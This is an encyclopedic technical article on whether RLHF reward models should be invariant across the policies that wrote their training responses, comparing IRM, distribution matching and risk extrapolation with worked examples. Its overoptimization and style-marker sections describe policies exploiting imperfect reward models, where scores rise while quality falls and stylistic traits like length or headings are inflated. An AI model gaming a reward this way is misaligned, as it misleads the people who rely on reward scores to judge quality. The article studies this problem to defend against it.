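# Invariance of reward models across the policies that generate responses

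## Reward models and the policies behind their training data

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes an AI system, picked the better of two responses. They then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

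The responses in the comparisons also come from policies, usually several, but not from the policy that training finally produces. A reward model can therefore do well on the responses it was trained on and badly on those it later has to score. One proposed remedy is to treat the policies that generated the training responses as separate sources and look for an invariant reward model, meaning one that relies only on what predicts preference in the same way across all of them.

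### From comparisons to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collect feedback on a policy's outputs, fit a reward model to the feedback, and optimize the policy against the reward model. In practice, developers repeat these steps.

The feedback is usually a choice between two responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful one or, in a separate exercise meant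 to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The choices are noisy. In the OpenAI project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. In the Anthropic project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

Because of that noise, the standard approach predicts a probability of preference and not a verdict. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that, for a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

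P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance if it is 2. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the labeler preferred and y⁻ is the other. With a gap of 2, the loss on a pair is 0.13 if the preferred response scores higher and 2.13 if it scores lower.

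This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. (Stiennon and colleagues used that freedom to set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero.) Suppose a reward model adds half a point to everything that policy A wrote. The half point cancels in a within-policy pair, where A wrote both responses, but it shifts the prediction in a cross-policy pair, with one response from A and one from B. Only cross-policy pairs therefore give direct evidence of whether A's responses are better than B's. By the conversion that Bai and colleagues give, a gap of one point of reward between policies equals about 174 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess, or a win rate of 73 percent.

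Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise its score, usually with a brake. In Stiennon's version the quantity to maximize is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the brake. Averaged over the responses that π writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training. A cheaper alternative, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone: draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n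 − 1)/n, which for n = 64 comes to about 3.2.

### Who wrote the responses

The summarization data show that a reward model's training responses can come from many sources. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists the number of labels for every pairing of sources. The first reward model had 10,790 labels on summaries from two sources, an early supervised model and the people who wrote the Reddit posts. The last had about 64,700 labels, on those human summaries and summaries from 20 policies: supervised models of several generations, best-of-n samplers with n from 8 to 512, and policies already trained by reinforcement learning against earlier reward models. About 41 percent of the labels compare two summaries from the same policy, about 44 percent compare a policy's summary with a human one, and the remaining 15 percent compare summaries from two different policies.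 The team says it chose sources by what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan.

Anthropic collected its data in three stages. The base stage holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, all from a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like a plain language model prompted with exemplary dialogues. For the next stage, the team trained a preference model (its term for a reward model) on the base data and used it to pick the best of several drafts, most often 16. That stage added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons. The final stage added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks, from RLHF-trained policies that the team replaced roughly weekly. The two replies in a pair could come from one model or from two. Each stage had its own class of model, so the stage gives some information about which model wrote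 a response, even where the exact model is unknown.

UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, contains only cross-policy comparisons. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 instructions and had four different models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and these grades determine the preferences. The dataset records which model wrote each answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page shows the grades in a grid of 17 models by 63,932 items, with 24 percent of the cells filled, about the share expected when four of 17 models answer each item. Cui and colleagues were concerned about authorship when they chose the pool, so they included models of different sizes from the same family to make one writing style appear at several levels of quality.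 Later collections use larger pools. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws on 30 models from 12 families, the largest with 671 billion parameters.

Data for testing reward models carry the same labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and keeps the identities of the 20 models. For a second test, the researchers drew 32 responses to each prompt from one model and checked which were correct. The votes between different models are cross-policy comparisons. Choosing among the 32 responses is a within-policy task, which is much closer to what a reward model does during reinforcement learning.

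### What changes when the policy changes

As the policy improves, the reward model has to score responses that were rare or absent in its training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift if only the frequency of inputs changes and the relation between input and label stays the same. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) describe covariate shift as the usual assumption behind importance weighting, which reweights old data to resemble new data. For preferences, it means that a labeler shown a particular pair would choose the same way no matter which policies wrote it, or when. That isn't guaranteed, since labelers' standards can drift over a long project. To check for drift, Stiennon's team included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human ones in most batches, and found the preference rate roughly constant.

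Covariate shift can harm a reward model only if the model misjudges some possible pairs. Real reward models have finite training data, and a network can fit that data with a feature that tracks quality only there. In a test case that seems to show this, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections, one that honestly admitted ignorance and one that was fluent but subtly wrong. The preference models strongly favoured the wrong answer, which was the worst error in the test set. The researchers suggest that one possible reason is that the training data contained only model-written text, so a human-written falsehood lay outside it.

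Results from OpenAI's web-browsing question-answering model hint that it matters which policies generate the training data. Best-of-n sampling did better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68 percent of the time, while reinforcement learning brought only a slight gain. *WebGPT* (2021) lists several possible causes. One is that most of the reward model's data came from best-of-n samplers and policies that imitated human demonstrations, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning. Another is that reinforcement learning is harder to tune, and no experiment separated the two causes.

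### Overoptimization

When a policy is optimized hard enough against an imperfect reward model, its score keeps rising while its responses get worse. Stiennon et al. (2020) found this by training a range of policies against one reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the initial policy, and having people compare the results with human summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

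Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each. They optimized a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to optimize the policy gave higher scores. The test probably understates the problem, because the responses in both halves came from the same policies and the test would miss any error the two models share.

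Collecting enough human judgments to measure the effect precisely is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization.

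With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller β means that optimization can go further before it starts to hurt. Larger proxies had smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

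They attribute the downturn mostly to the shift in distribution. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy can learn to reward length, and the policy will then write answers far longer than those for which longer was better. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiments varied the size of the reward model, the amount of data and the size of the policy, but never the mix of policies that generated the compared responses. The KL penalty did not fix the problem in this setup. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

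The rise-and-fall description has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the gold-model study as its closest predecessor, and reports that others have found the same inverted U in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also notes that a gap remained, because Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

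### Invariant risk minimization

The idea of using the source of data to identify unreliable correlations comes from outside RLHF. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that has learned to tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground, because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass and most camels on sand. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with cows on grass 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. The difference between countries shows that the link between cows and grass is unreliable. Mixing the two collections would hide this difference, so Arjovsky and colleagues keep the data separated into environments, each collected under its own conditions.

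A small example from the paper illustrates the method's goal. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ and the noise in Y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on both variables puts weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Because it relies heavily on X₂, its error has no upper limit in new environments where something other than Y sets X₂. A regression on X₁ alone predicts less accurately in training, but its weight is 1 in both training environments and in the new one.

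The definition generalizes this. Let Rᵉ be the expected loss in environment e, let Φ turn an input into a representation, and let w be a predictor that works on the representation. Then Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments E if there is a single w such that

w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every e in E.

Under this condition, the same predictor w is the best available for the representation Φ in every environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) minimizes the sum of the losses Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) subject to that condition. It has to minimize the losses as well because a representation that discards everything is also invariant, but useless. For a reward model, the natural representation of a pair of responses is the gap between their scores. The condition then requires that, for any given gap, the higher-scoring response be preferred equally often in every environment.

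Solving the constrained problem exactly is hard, since every trial value of Φ calls for a fresh optimization in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w as the number 1 and checks whether some other multiplier would do better:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

In a reward model, w multiplies the reward. For each pair of responses, Δ is the first response's score minus the second's, and the label z is 1 if the labeler preferred the first and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss in environment e with respect to w, at w = 1, is the average of (σ(Δ) − z) · Δ over that environment's pairs. If the reward model scores every first response exactly 1 higher than the second, it predicts that labelers will prefer the first 73 percent of the time. In an environment where they do, the derivative is zero. In an environment where they prefer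 the first only 60 percent of the time, the derivative is 0.13 and the penalty is 0.017λ, which pushes training away from whatever feature produced the overconfident gaps.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor with a convex loss is invariant if and only if the derivative is zero in every environment. A zero derivative is a weaker check for a neural reward model because the derivative is averaged over each environment, so reward gaps that are too wide on some pairs can cancel gaps that are too narrow on others.

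A preference dataset that records which policy wrote each response can be divided into environments, one for each policy or one for each pair of policies. Requiring a reward model to be invariant across these environments might protect it against the shift that reinforcement learning causes, or it might penalize better policies for being better. The three positions are to require invariance, to keep the differences between policies in the reward, and to refit the reward model as the policy changes. The third is at least as old as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed training the reward model and the agent concurrently.

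## Different requirements that are all called invariance

Researchers use the word invariance for at least three different requirements. Applied to the policies behind a preference dataset, they are:

- equal score distributions: the reward model's scores, or its internal features, have the same distribution for every policy
- the same optimal predictor: the IRM condition, that a given gap between two scores goes with the same win rate in every environment
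- equal loss: the reward model's prediction loss is the same in every environment

A reward model can meet one of these requirements and fail the other two, so part of the dispute over invariant reward models is about which requirement people mean.

### Two policies and an exactly correct reward model

Suppose that every response is either good, with a true reward of 2, or bad, with a true reward of 0. Policy A writes a good response 20 percent of the time and policy B 50 percent of the time. Labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer a good response to a bad one 88 percent of the time and are equally likely to choose either of two responses of equal quality. The reward model being tested has learned the true rewards exactly. No other model could predict these labelers better, so if this one fails a requirement, enforcing that requirement would make it worse, at least in this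 example.

A labeler may see two responses from A, two from B, or one of each. These pairings differ in how often the two responses match in quality. Two responses from A are both bad 64 percent of the time and both good 4 percent of the time, so they match in 68 percent of pairs.

| Pair | Responses match in quality | Good beats bad | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from A | 68% | 88% | 0.588 |
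| Two responses from B | 50% | 88% | 0.529 |
| One from A, one from B | 50% | 88% | 0.529 |

The losses follow from the share of matched pairs. On a matched pair, the correct model predicts 50 percent and incurs a loss of log 2, or 0.693. On a mixed pair, with one good and one bad response, its average loss is 0.365 rather than zero because labelers pick the worse response 12 percent of the time.

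### Equal score distributions

With r for the reward model's score, this requirement is

P(r(x, y) ≤ t | y from A) = P(r(x, y) ≤ t | y from B), for every t.

The idea comes from domain adaptation, which adapts a classifier from one data source to another by training it on features that have the same distribution in both. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models, but compares bins of responses, grouped by length for example, instead of policies. It penalizes differences between the bins' score distributions.

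The correct reward model fails this test because its average score is 0.4 for A's responses and 1.0 for B's. If a model scores all good responses alike and all bad responses alike, only the gap between the two scores has to be right, and the score distributions for A and B are the same only when that gap is zero.

A soft penalty does less damage than a strict requirement, but it does some damage at any strength. If the squared difference between the policies' average scores is added to the sum of the two within-policy losses, the total is smallest when a good response scores about 0.84 higher than a bad one, down from 2 without the penalty. The model then predicts that a good response beats a bad one 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 88 percent.

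Wang and colleagues also test a version that compares preferred responses only with preferred ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones. This would not help here, because the preferred responses in within-policy pairs have an average true reward of 0.64 if they come from A and 1.38 if they come from B. A's average is lower because many of its preferred responses are bad responses that were paired with other bad responses.

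Advocates of the other two requirements have objected to this one on general grounds. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching feature distributions can enforce "the wrong type of invariance". In their regression example, X₁ varies more in one environment than in the other, so a method that matches distributions would reject X₁, the only variable worth keeping. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, distinguish invariant representations, which have the same distribution in every environment, from invariant predictors, which have the same relation to the label in every environment. They call it a mistake to force a classifier to predict each label at the same rate in every environment when the true rates differ. The true rates differ when policies differ in quality, and the error that the requirement causes grows with that difference.

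### The same optimal predictor

To test the correct reward model against the IRM condition, multiply all its scores by a number w and find the w that minimizes the loss in each environment. If m is the share of mixed pairs in an environment (0.32 for two responses from A and 0.5 for the other pairings), the loss is

L(w) = (1 − m) log 2 + m · h(w), where h(w) = −0.88 log σ(2w) − 0.12 log σ(−2w).

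The choice of policies affects only m. A smaller m makes the curve shallower but leaves its lowest point at w = 1. The best multiplier is therefore 1 for within-A, within-B and cross-policy pairs, so the IRM penalty on the correct model is zero.

The condition is close to calibration, a more familiar property. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, 90 percent turn out positive. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 90 percent chance of illness. If 85 percent of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95 percent in another, the classifier probably relies on features whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals. They prove that a binary classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is also invariant in IRM's sense.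 Conversely, a single transformation of an invariant classifier's output makes it calibrated in every training environment without increasing its squared error.

That result lets developers check a reward model without retraining it. They can take all the pairs for which the model predicts 88 percent, group them by the policies that wrote them, and count how often the favoured response won in each group. Wald and colleagues stress that passing isn't enough, since a reward model that gives every response the same score can also pass.

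The correct reward model satisfies IRM's requirement because these labelers apply one rule to every text, whoever wrote it. This also limits what IRM can offer. Krueger and colleagues point out that under covariate shift the full input already predicts the label in the same way everywhere, so they don't expect IRM to beat ordinary training. A reward model can gain from IRM only if there is another problem, such as too little data to separate quality from the features that happen to accompany it.

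### Equal loss

Krueger and colleagues proposed the equal-loss requirement under the name risk extrapolation. The simpler of their two versions minimizes

Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(Rᵉ),

where Rᵉ is the loss in environment e, the variance runs over environments, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They demonstrate it on images of digits whose colour predicts the label better than their shape does, but to a different degree in each training environment. A classifier that goes by colour has unequal losses, so the penalty pushes it towards shape. The penalty can do this by raising the loss in the environment where the classifier was doing best, which Krueger and colleagues admit is counter-intuitive.

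The correct reward model has a loss of 0.588 on A's pairs and 0.529 on B's, so the penalty counts against it. Its loss on A is higher because more of A's pairs are toss-ups, and no model could predict them better. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that has learned too little from data that is inherently noisy, and they expect IRM to do better when some environments are harder than others.

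Making the losses exactly equal would ruin this reward model. Because A and B have different shares of mixed pairs, their losses are equal only where h(w) equals log 2, at w = 0 and w ≈ 2.9. The model ignores quality at the first value and is far too confident about it at the second. In both cases the loss is 0.693 in every environment, the same as if the model gave each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

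A moderate penalty, however, has no effect here. Every environment's loss is lowest at w = 1, so a small change in w from that value barely alters the losses or the variance between them. If the variance is calculated as the average squared deviation, the correct model remains the best choice on within-policy pairs until β passes about 154. The penalty on score distributions has no such threshold, because any change in w immediately changes the average scores. A β of 154 is not far outside the range that researchers use, since the colour experiment includes β = 100.

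A simple way to fix the flaw is to use the difference between each environment's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach there with the same representation. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, list a penalty of this sort alongside those of IRMv1 and risk extrapolation. This penalty is zero for the correct reward model, because 0.588 and 0.529 are the lowest losses possible on A's and B's pairs.

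Some authors treat equal loss as a version of IRM. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RMBRec*, build a shopping recommender in which each type of user behaviour, such as viewing or buying, is an environment. They penalize the variance of the losses across behaviours and call this "an efficient approximation to invariant risk minimization". The approximation fails when environments differ in difficulty, as they do even in the regression that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM, where the invariant solution has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

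### The parallel with fairness

Research on algorithmic fairness has its own versions of these requirements. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, match them up by treating the environment as a protected attribute, such as sex or race. A lender's credit scores illustrate the correspondence:

| Requirement | Fairness criterion | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
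| Equal score distributions | Demographic parity | Each group gets loans at the same rate |
| Same optimal predictor | Calibration within groups | Applicants with the same score repay equally often in every group |
| Equal loss | Risk parity | The scores predict repayment equally well in every group |

The IRM condition is slightly weaker than full calibration. It requires only that a given score mean the same thing in every group, while full calibration also requires the stated probability to be the true one.

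Demographic parity and calibration conflict whenever the groups have different rates of actual outcomes. If a lender's predicted probabilities are calibrated, their average in each group equals that group's actual repayment rate, so groups with different repayment rates must have different distributions of predictions. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) cites earlier fairness research for the claim that the two criteria are often incompatible. In the two-policy example, a calibrated estimate of the chance that a response is good must average 20 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

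The parallel with fairness research is closer in the mathematics than in the motives, because a language model's responses have no claim to equal treatment comparable to people's. Fairness researchers sometimes want a model to disregard a difference that is real in the data. In a census dataset that Creager and colleagues use, 31 percent of non-Black men and 6 percent of Black women have the positive label, a high income. They treat such correlations as spurious to reduce unequal treatment. To test whether a model relies on them, they made a version of the dataset in which 94 percent of men and 6 percent of women have the positive label in training, with the figures reversed in testing.

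### What authorship predicts

In the most literal sense, a reward model is already invariant to which policy wrote a response, because its only inputs are the prompt and the response. If policies A and B both answer the same question with the word "Canberra", both answers get the same score. Any difference between the policies' scores comes from differences in what they write.

A stricter notion of invariance compares a response with what it would have been under other conditions. Wang and colleagues call a reward model counterfactually invariant to length if its score would be the same had the response been longer or shorter. The right comparison is unclear when the condition is which policy wrote the response. Attributing the same text to another policy doesn't change its score. A new response from the other policy may be better or worse, in which case the score should change. The remaining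 option is to compare the response with a version that has the same content in the other policy's style, but preference datasets rarely contain such pairs.

Authorship can still predict which response a labeler will prefer, and for a legitimate reason. In the example, B's response is good and A's is bad in 40 percent of cross-policy pairs, the reverse holds in 10 percent, and the two match in the other half. B therefore wins

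0.40 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 61 percent

of the time. Someone who knew only the authors' names could use this to bring the loss on cross-policy pairs down from 0.693 to 0.667. Knowing the quality of both responses brings it down to 0.529, and the names then add nothing. Between two good responses, B wins half the time.

The IRM condition doesn't rule out a reward model that scores responses only by which policy wrote them. Suppose such a model can recognize the policy from the style of the text. It does best by scoring B's responses about 0.47 above A's, which yields the correct 61 percent in cross-policy pairs. The two responses in a within-policy pair get equal scores, so the model predicts 50 percent, which is also correct on average. The model is calibrated in all three environments, so its IRM penalty is zero.

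Adding policies barely helps the invariance requirement rule out a model that gives each policy one fixed score. If a policy C writes good responses 80 percent of the time, such a model can still match the win rate in every pairing to within half a percentage point. IRM rejects the model only because IRM also minimizes the loss, and the correct model has a lower loss. IRM therefore has less basis for rejecting it when quality is hard to learn and authorship is easy to spot.

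### Pairs with two authors

Score distributions are computed over single responses, each generated by one policy. Preference labels and losses are defined on pairs, and the two responses in a pair may come from different policies. A label on a pair from policies A and B depends on both, so it belongs to neither policy's environment alone. The recommender of Cai and colleagues avoids this difficulty because each of its pairs compares an item the user chose with one the user did not choose, within a single type of behaviour.

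The simplest solution is to keep only within-policy pairs and treat each policy as an environment. This would keep about 41 percent of the labels in the OpenAI summarization data and none in UltraFeedback, which has only cross-policy pairs. Discarding the cross-policy pairs would also remove the only direct evidence of which policy is better.

Alternatively, each pairing of policies can be an environment, as in the table for the two-policy example. The number of environments then grows quickly with the number of policies. UltraFeedback's 17 models form 136 pairings, and since each instruction's four answers give six response pairs, each pairing has about 2,800 response pairs on average. The order of the two responses within a pair doesn't matter for IRM or for equal loss, since swapping them changes neither the loss nor its derivative. Order does matter when comparing raw predictions. The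 correct model gives the first response an average 39 percent chance of being preferred if A's response always comes first, and 50 percent if the order is random.

A third option is to put each cross-policy pair into the environments of both policies that produced it. The correct model still passes the IRM test, because this changes only how often each kind of pair occurs. But the environments then share many of their labels, which makes them more alike and less useful for identifying unreliable features.

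It would be a mistake to put each cross-policy pair into the environment of whichever policy won. Among the mixed pairs that B won, the good response won 97 percent of the time, because B usually wins by having the good response. Among those that A won, the good response won only 65 percent of the time. The correct model predicts 88 percent for both, so it looks underconfident in B's environment and overconfident in A's. IRM would then penalize it for a pattern that the sorting created. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest.

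Creager and colleagues deliberately search for the division of a dataset that most violates the IRM condition, to expose the faults of a model that relies on the wrong feature. One such division puts all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. On the coloured digits, environments found in this way raised IRM's test accuracy from 65.5 to 68.4 percent, about one standard deviation. In a separate regression test, however, the method found useful environments only when the initial model relied mainly on the wrong feature. With preference data, no one knows in advance whether the initial reward model is wrong in this way, so it is safer to assign environments by the prompt, the responses and their authors, and never by which response won.

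## The case for invariance: a policy's style can stand in for quality

If policy B usually beats policy A, any distinctive stylistic trait of B's text will help predict which response labelers prefer, even if labelers don't care about the trait. A reward model can then lower its loss by scoring the trait instead of quality. But the trait predicts preference only between responses from different policies, not between responses from the same policy. A training method can use this difference to separate the trait from quality.

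### Authorship is legible in text

The argument requires policies to be recognizable from their responses, and they are. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier identified which chatbot wrote a new response 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3 percent for four smaller open models.

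Formatting explains only part of this. For the smaller models, accuracy was still 93.0 percent when the prompts asked for a single short paragraph, and 91.4 percent when they forbade lists, bold type and other markup. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy, so much of the signal is in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90 percent after another model reworded or translated the responses, so some of the signal is in the content. Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as more detailed and Claude's as more concise. An answer's level of detail may well affect its quality, which complicates the argument a little.

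Some policies are much harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, accuracy was 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Responses from one model with different sampling settings were barely distinguishable. But a base model and its instruction-tuned version could be told apart 96.8 percent of the time. The danger is therefore probably greatest in datasets like UltraFeedback, which mix many model families, but policies from a single family can differ in style too.

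Unlike reward models, these classifiers were built to identify authors. They show that a text contains information about its author, but whether a reward model uses that information depends on whether doing so lowers its training loss.

### A style marker in the two-policy example

In the earlier example, A writes a good response 20 percent of the time and B 50 percent. Suppose 90 percent of B's responses and 10 percent of A's contain some stock phrase. Labelers ignore the phrase, and within each policy it is equally common in good and bad responses.

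Consider first a reward model that can detect only this marker. In 82 percent of cross-policy pairs, exactly one response has the marker, and that response is nearly always B's. Since B wins 61 percent of cross-policy pairs, the marked response wins

(0.81 × 0.614 + 0.01 × 0.386) / 0.82 ≈ 61 percent

of the pairs in which the marker appears once. The loss on cross-policy pairs is lowest when the marker adds about 0.45 to a response's score. In within-policy pairs the marked response wins exactly half the time, so the best weight there is 0. No weight other than 0 suits both kinds of pair, and the IRM condition therefore removes the marker.

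IRM can catch this marker, unlike perfect recognition of authors, because B sometimes omits the marker and A sometimes uses it.

Even so, the practical version of IRM needs a strong penalty to remove the marker's influence. With one environment for A's pairs, one for B's and one for cross-policy pairs, the marker's weight is 0.31 without a penalty, about 0.32 with λ = 10 and about 0.03 with λ = 200. The penalty term is small before it is multiplied by λ, because only 18 percent of within-policy pairs differ in the marker and the model is only slightly overconfident about them.

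A well-specified reward model with ample data gives the marker a weight of 0 if it can detect both quality and the marker. But if it misjudges the quality of one response in five, the best weight for the marker on cross-policy pairs is about 0.33, however much data there is. The marker helps identify which policy wrote the response, and that is evidence about the quality the model failed to detect. Relying on the marker is sound for prediction on this dataset, but not once reinforcement learning produces the marker without the quality.

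*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs and treats β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the reward instead of using a separate reward model. In their simplified theory, a policy comes to rely on style either because differences in style predict the winner directly or because they accompany differences in quality. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more pairs from it doesn't help.

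One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style, with the winner chosen at random. A tie has no effect if the policy's implicit reward is the same for both responses, and its effect grows with the difference between the rewards. This method doesn't require a record of which policy wrote each response, but it does require a way to change a response's style without changing its quality.

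### When authorship decides the label

The style problem is worst when the label depends only on which policy wrote the response. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) deliberately label data this way in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

To test it, Geng and colleagues had two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answer the same prompts, and always labeled the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3, a preference dataset with responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5 percent of the Qwen pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead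 gave a score of 62.9. Pairs from two Llama models also raised the score, to 61.1. Geng and colleagues infer from this that the method doesn't depend on the quirks of one model family.

One of their controlled tests shows how much training can amplify a difference in style. They trained a Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model used an average of 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned nearly every word into a heading. The test targeted headings on purpose, but DPO does not distinguish intended differences from unintended ones.

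Suppose size-based labels always favour B in the two-policy example. With unlimited data and perfect detection of quality, the best weights become 1.39 for quality and 4.39 for the marker. A bad response with the marker then outscores a good response without it by 3 points, so the model gives the bad response a 95 percent chance of being preferred. Invariance across policies can't correct this, because a dataset from a single pair of policies has only one environment.

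### One pair of generators or many

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a style feature predicts the label in such a dataset. Let p_c be the share of responses with feature f from the model whose responses are always chosen, and p_r the share from the model whose responses are always rejected. If the two models write independently, a guess based on the feature alone is right with probability

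Acc_f = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the feature is more common in chosen responses, the guess is right whenever only the chosen response has it, which happens with probability p_c(1 − p_r), and half the time when both responses have it or neither does. For the marker in the example, the guess is 90 percent accurate with size-based labels and would be 59 percent accurate with labelers' actual choices.

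More data from the same two models leaves this accuracy unchanged. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem. Suppose B used the marker in 90 percent of its mathematics answers and 10 percent of its coding answers, and A did the reverse. Over an equal mix of the two subjects, the marker would not help distinguish the models, but within each subject it would distinguish them with 90 percent accuracy. A neural network can easily tell mathematics from code, so it could learn to use the marker differently in each.

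The second result assumes that the data come from a pool of models and that the judge chooses on quality alone. The formula then uses the absolute value of the average gap over all pairs instead of the absolute gap. If style and quality are unrelated across the pool, this average is zero and the feature predicts nothing. Curci and colleagues note that this condition fails if, for example, stronger models tend to write longer answers.

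Adding a third policy, C, to the running example can either remove or increase the reward model's reliance on the marker. Suppose C writes good responses 80 percent of the time and the three cross-policy pairings are equally common. If C uses the marker as rarely as A does, the weight learned by a model that detects only the marker falls from 0.45 to 0. If C uses it as often as B does, the weight rises to 0.62, because both of the better policies now use the marker often. A diverse pool doesn't help in that case, but within-policy pairs still show that the marker doesn't indicate quality. This is the best reason to require invariance in addition to diverse data.

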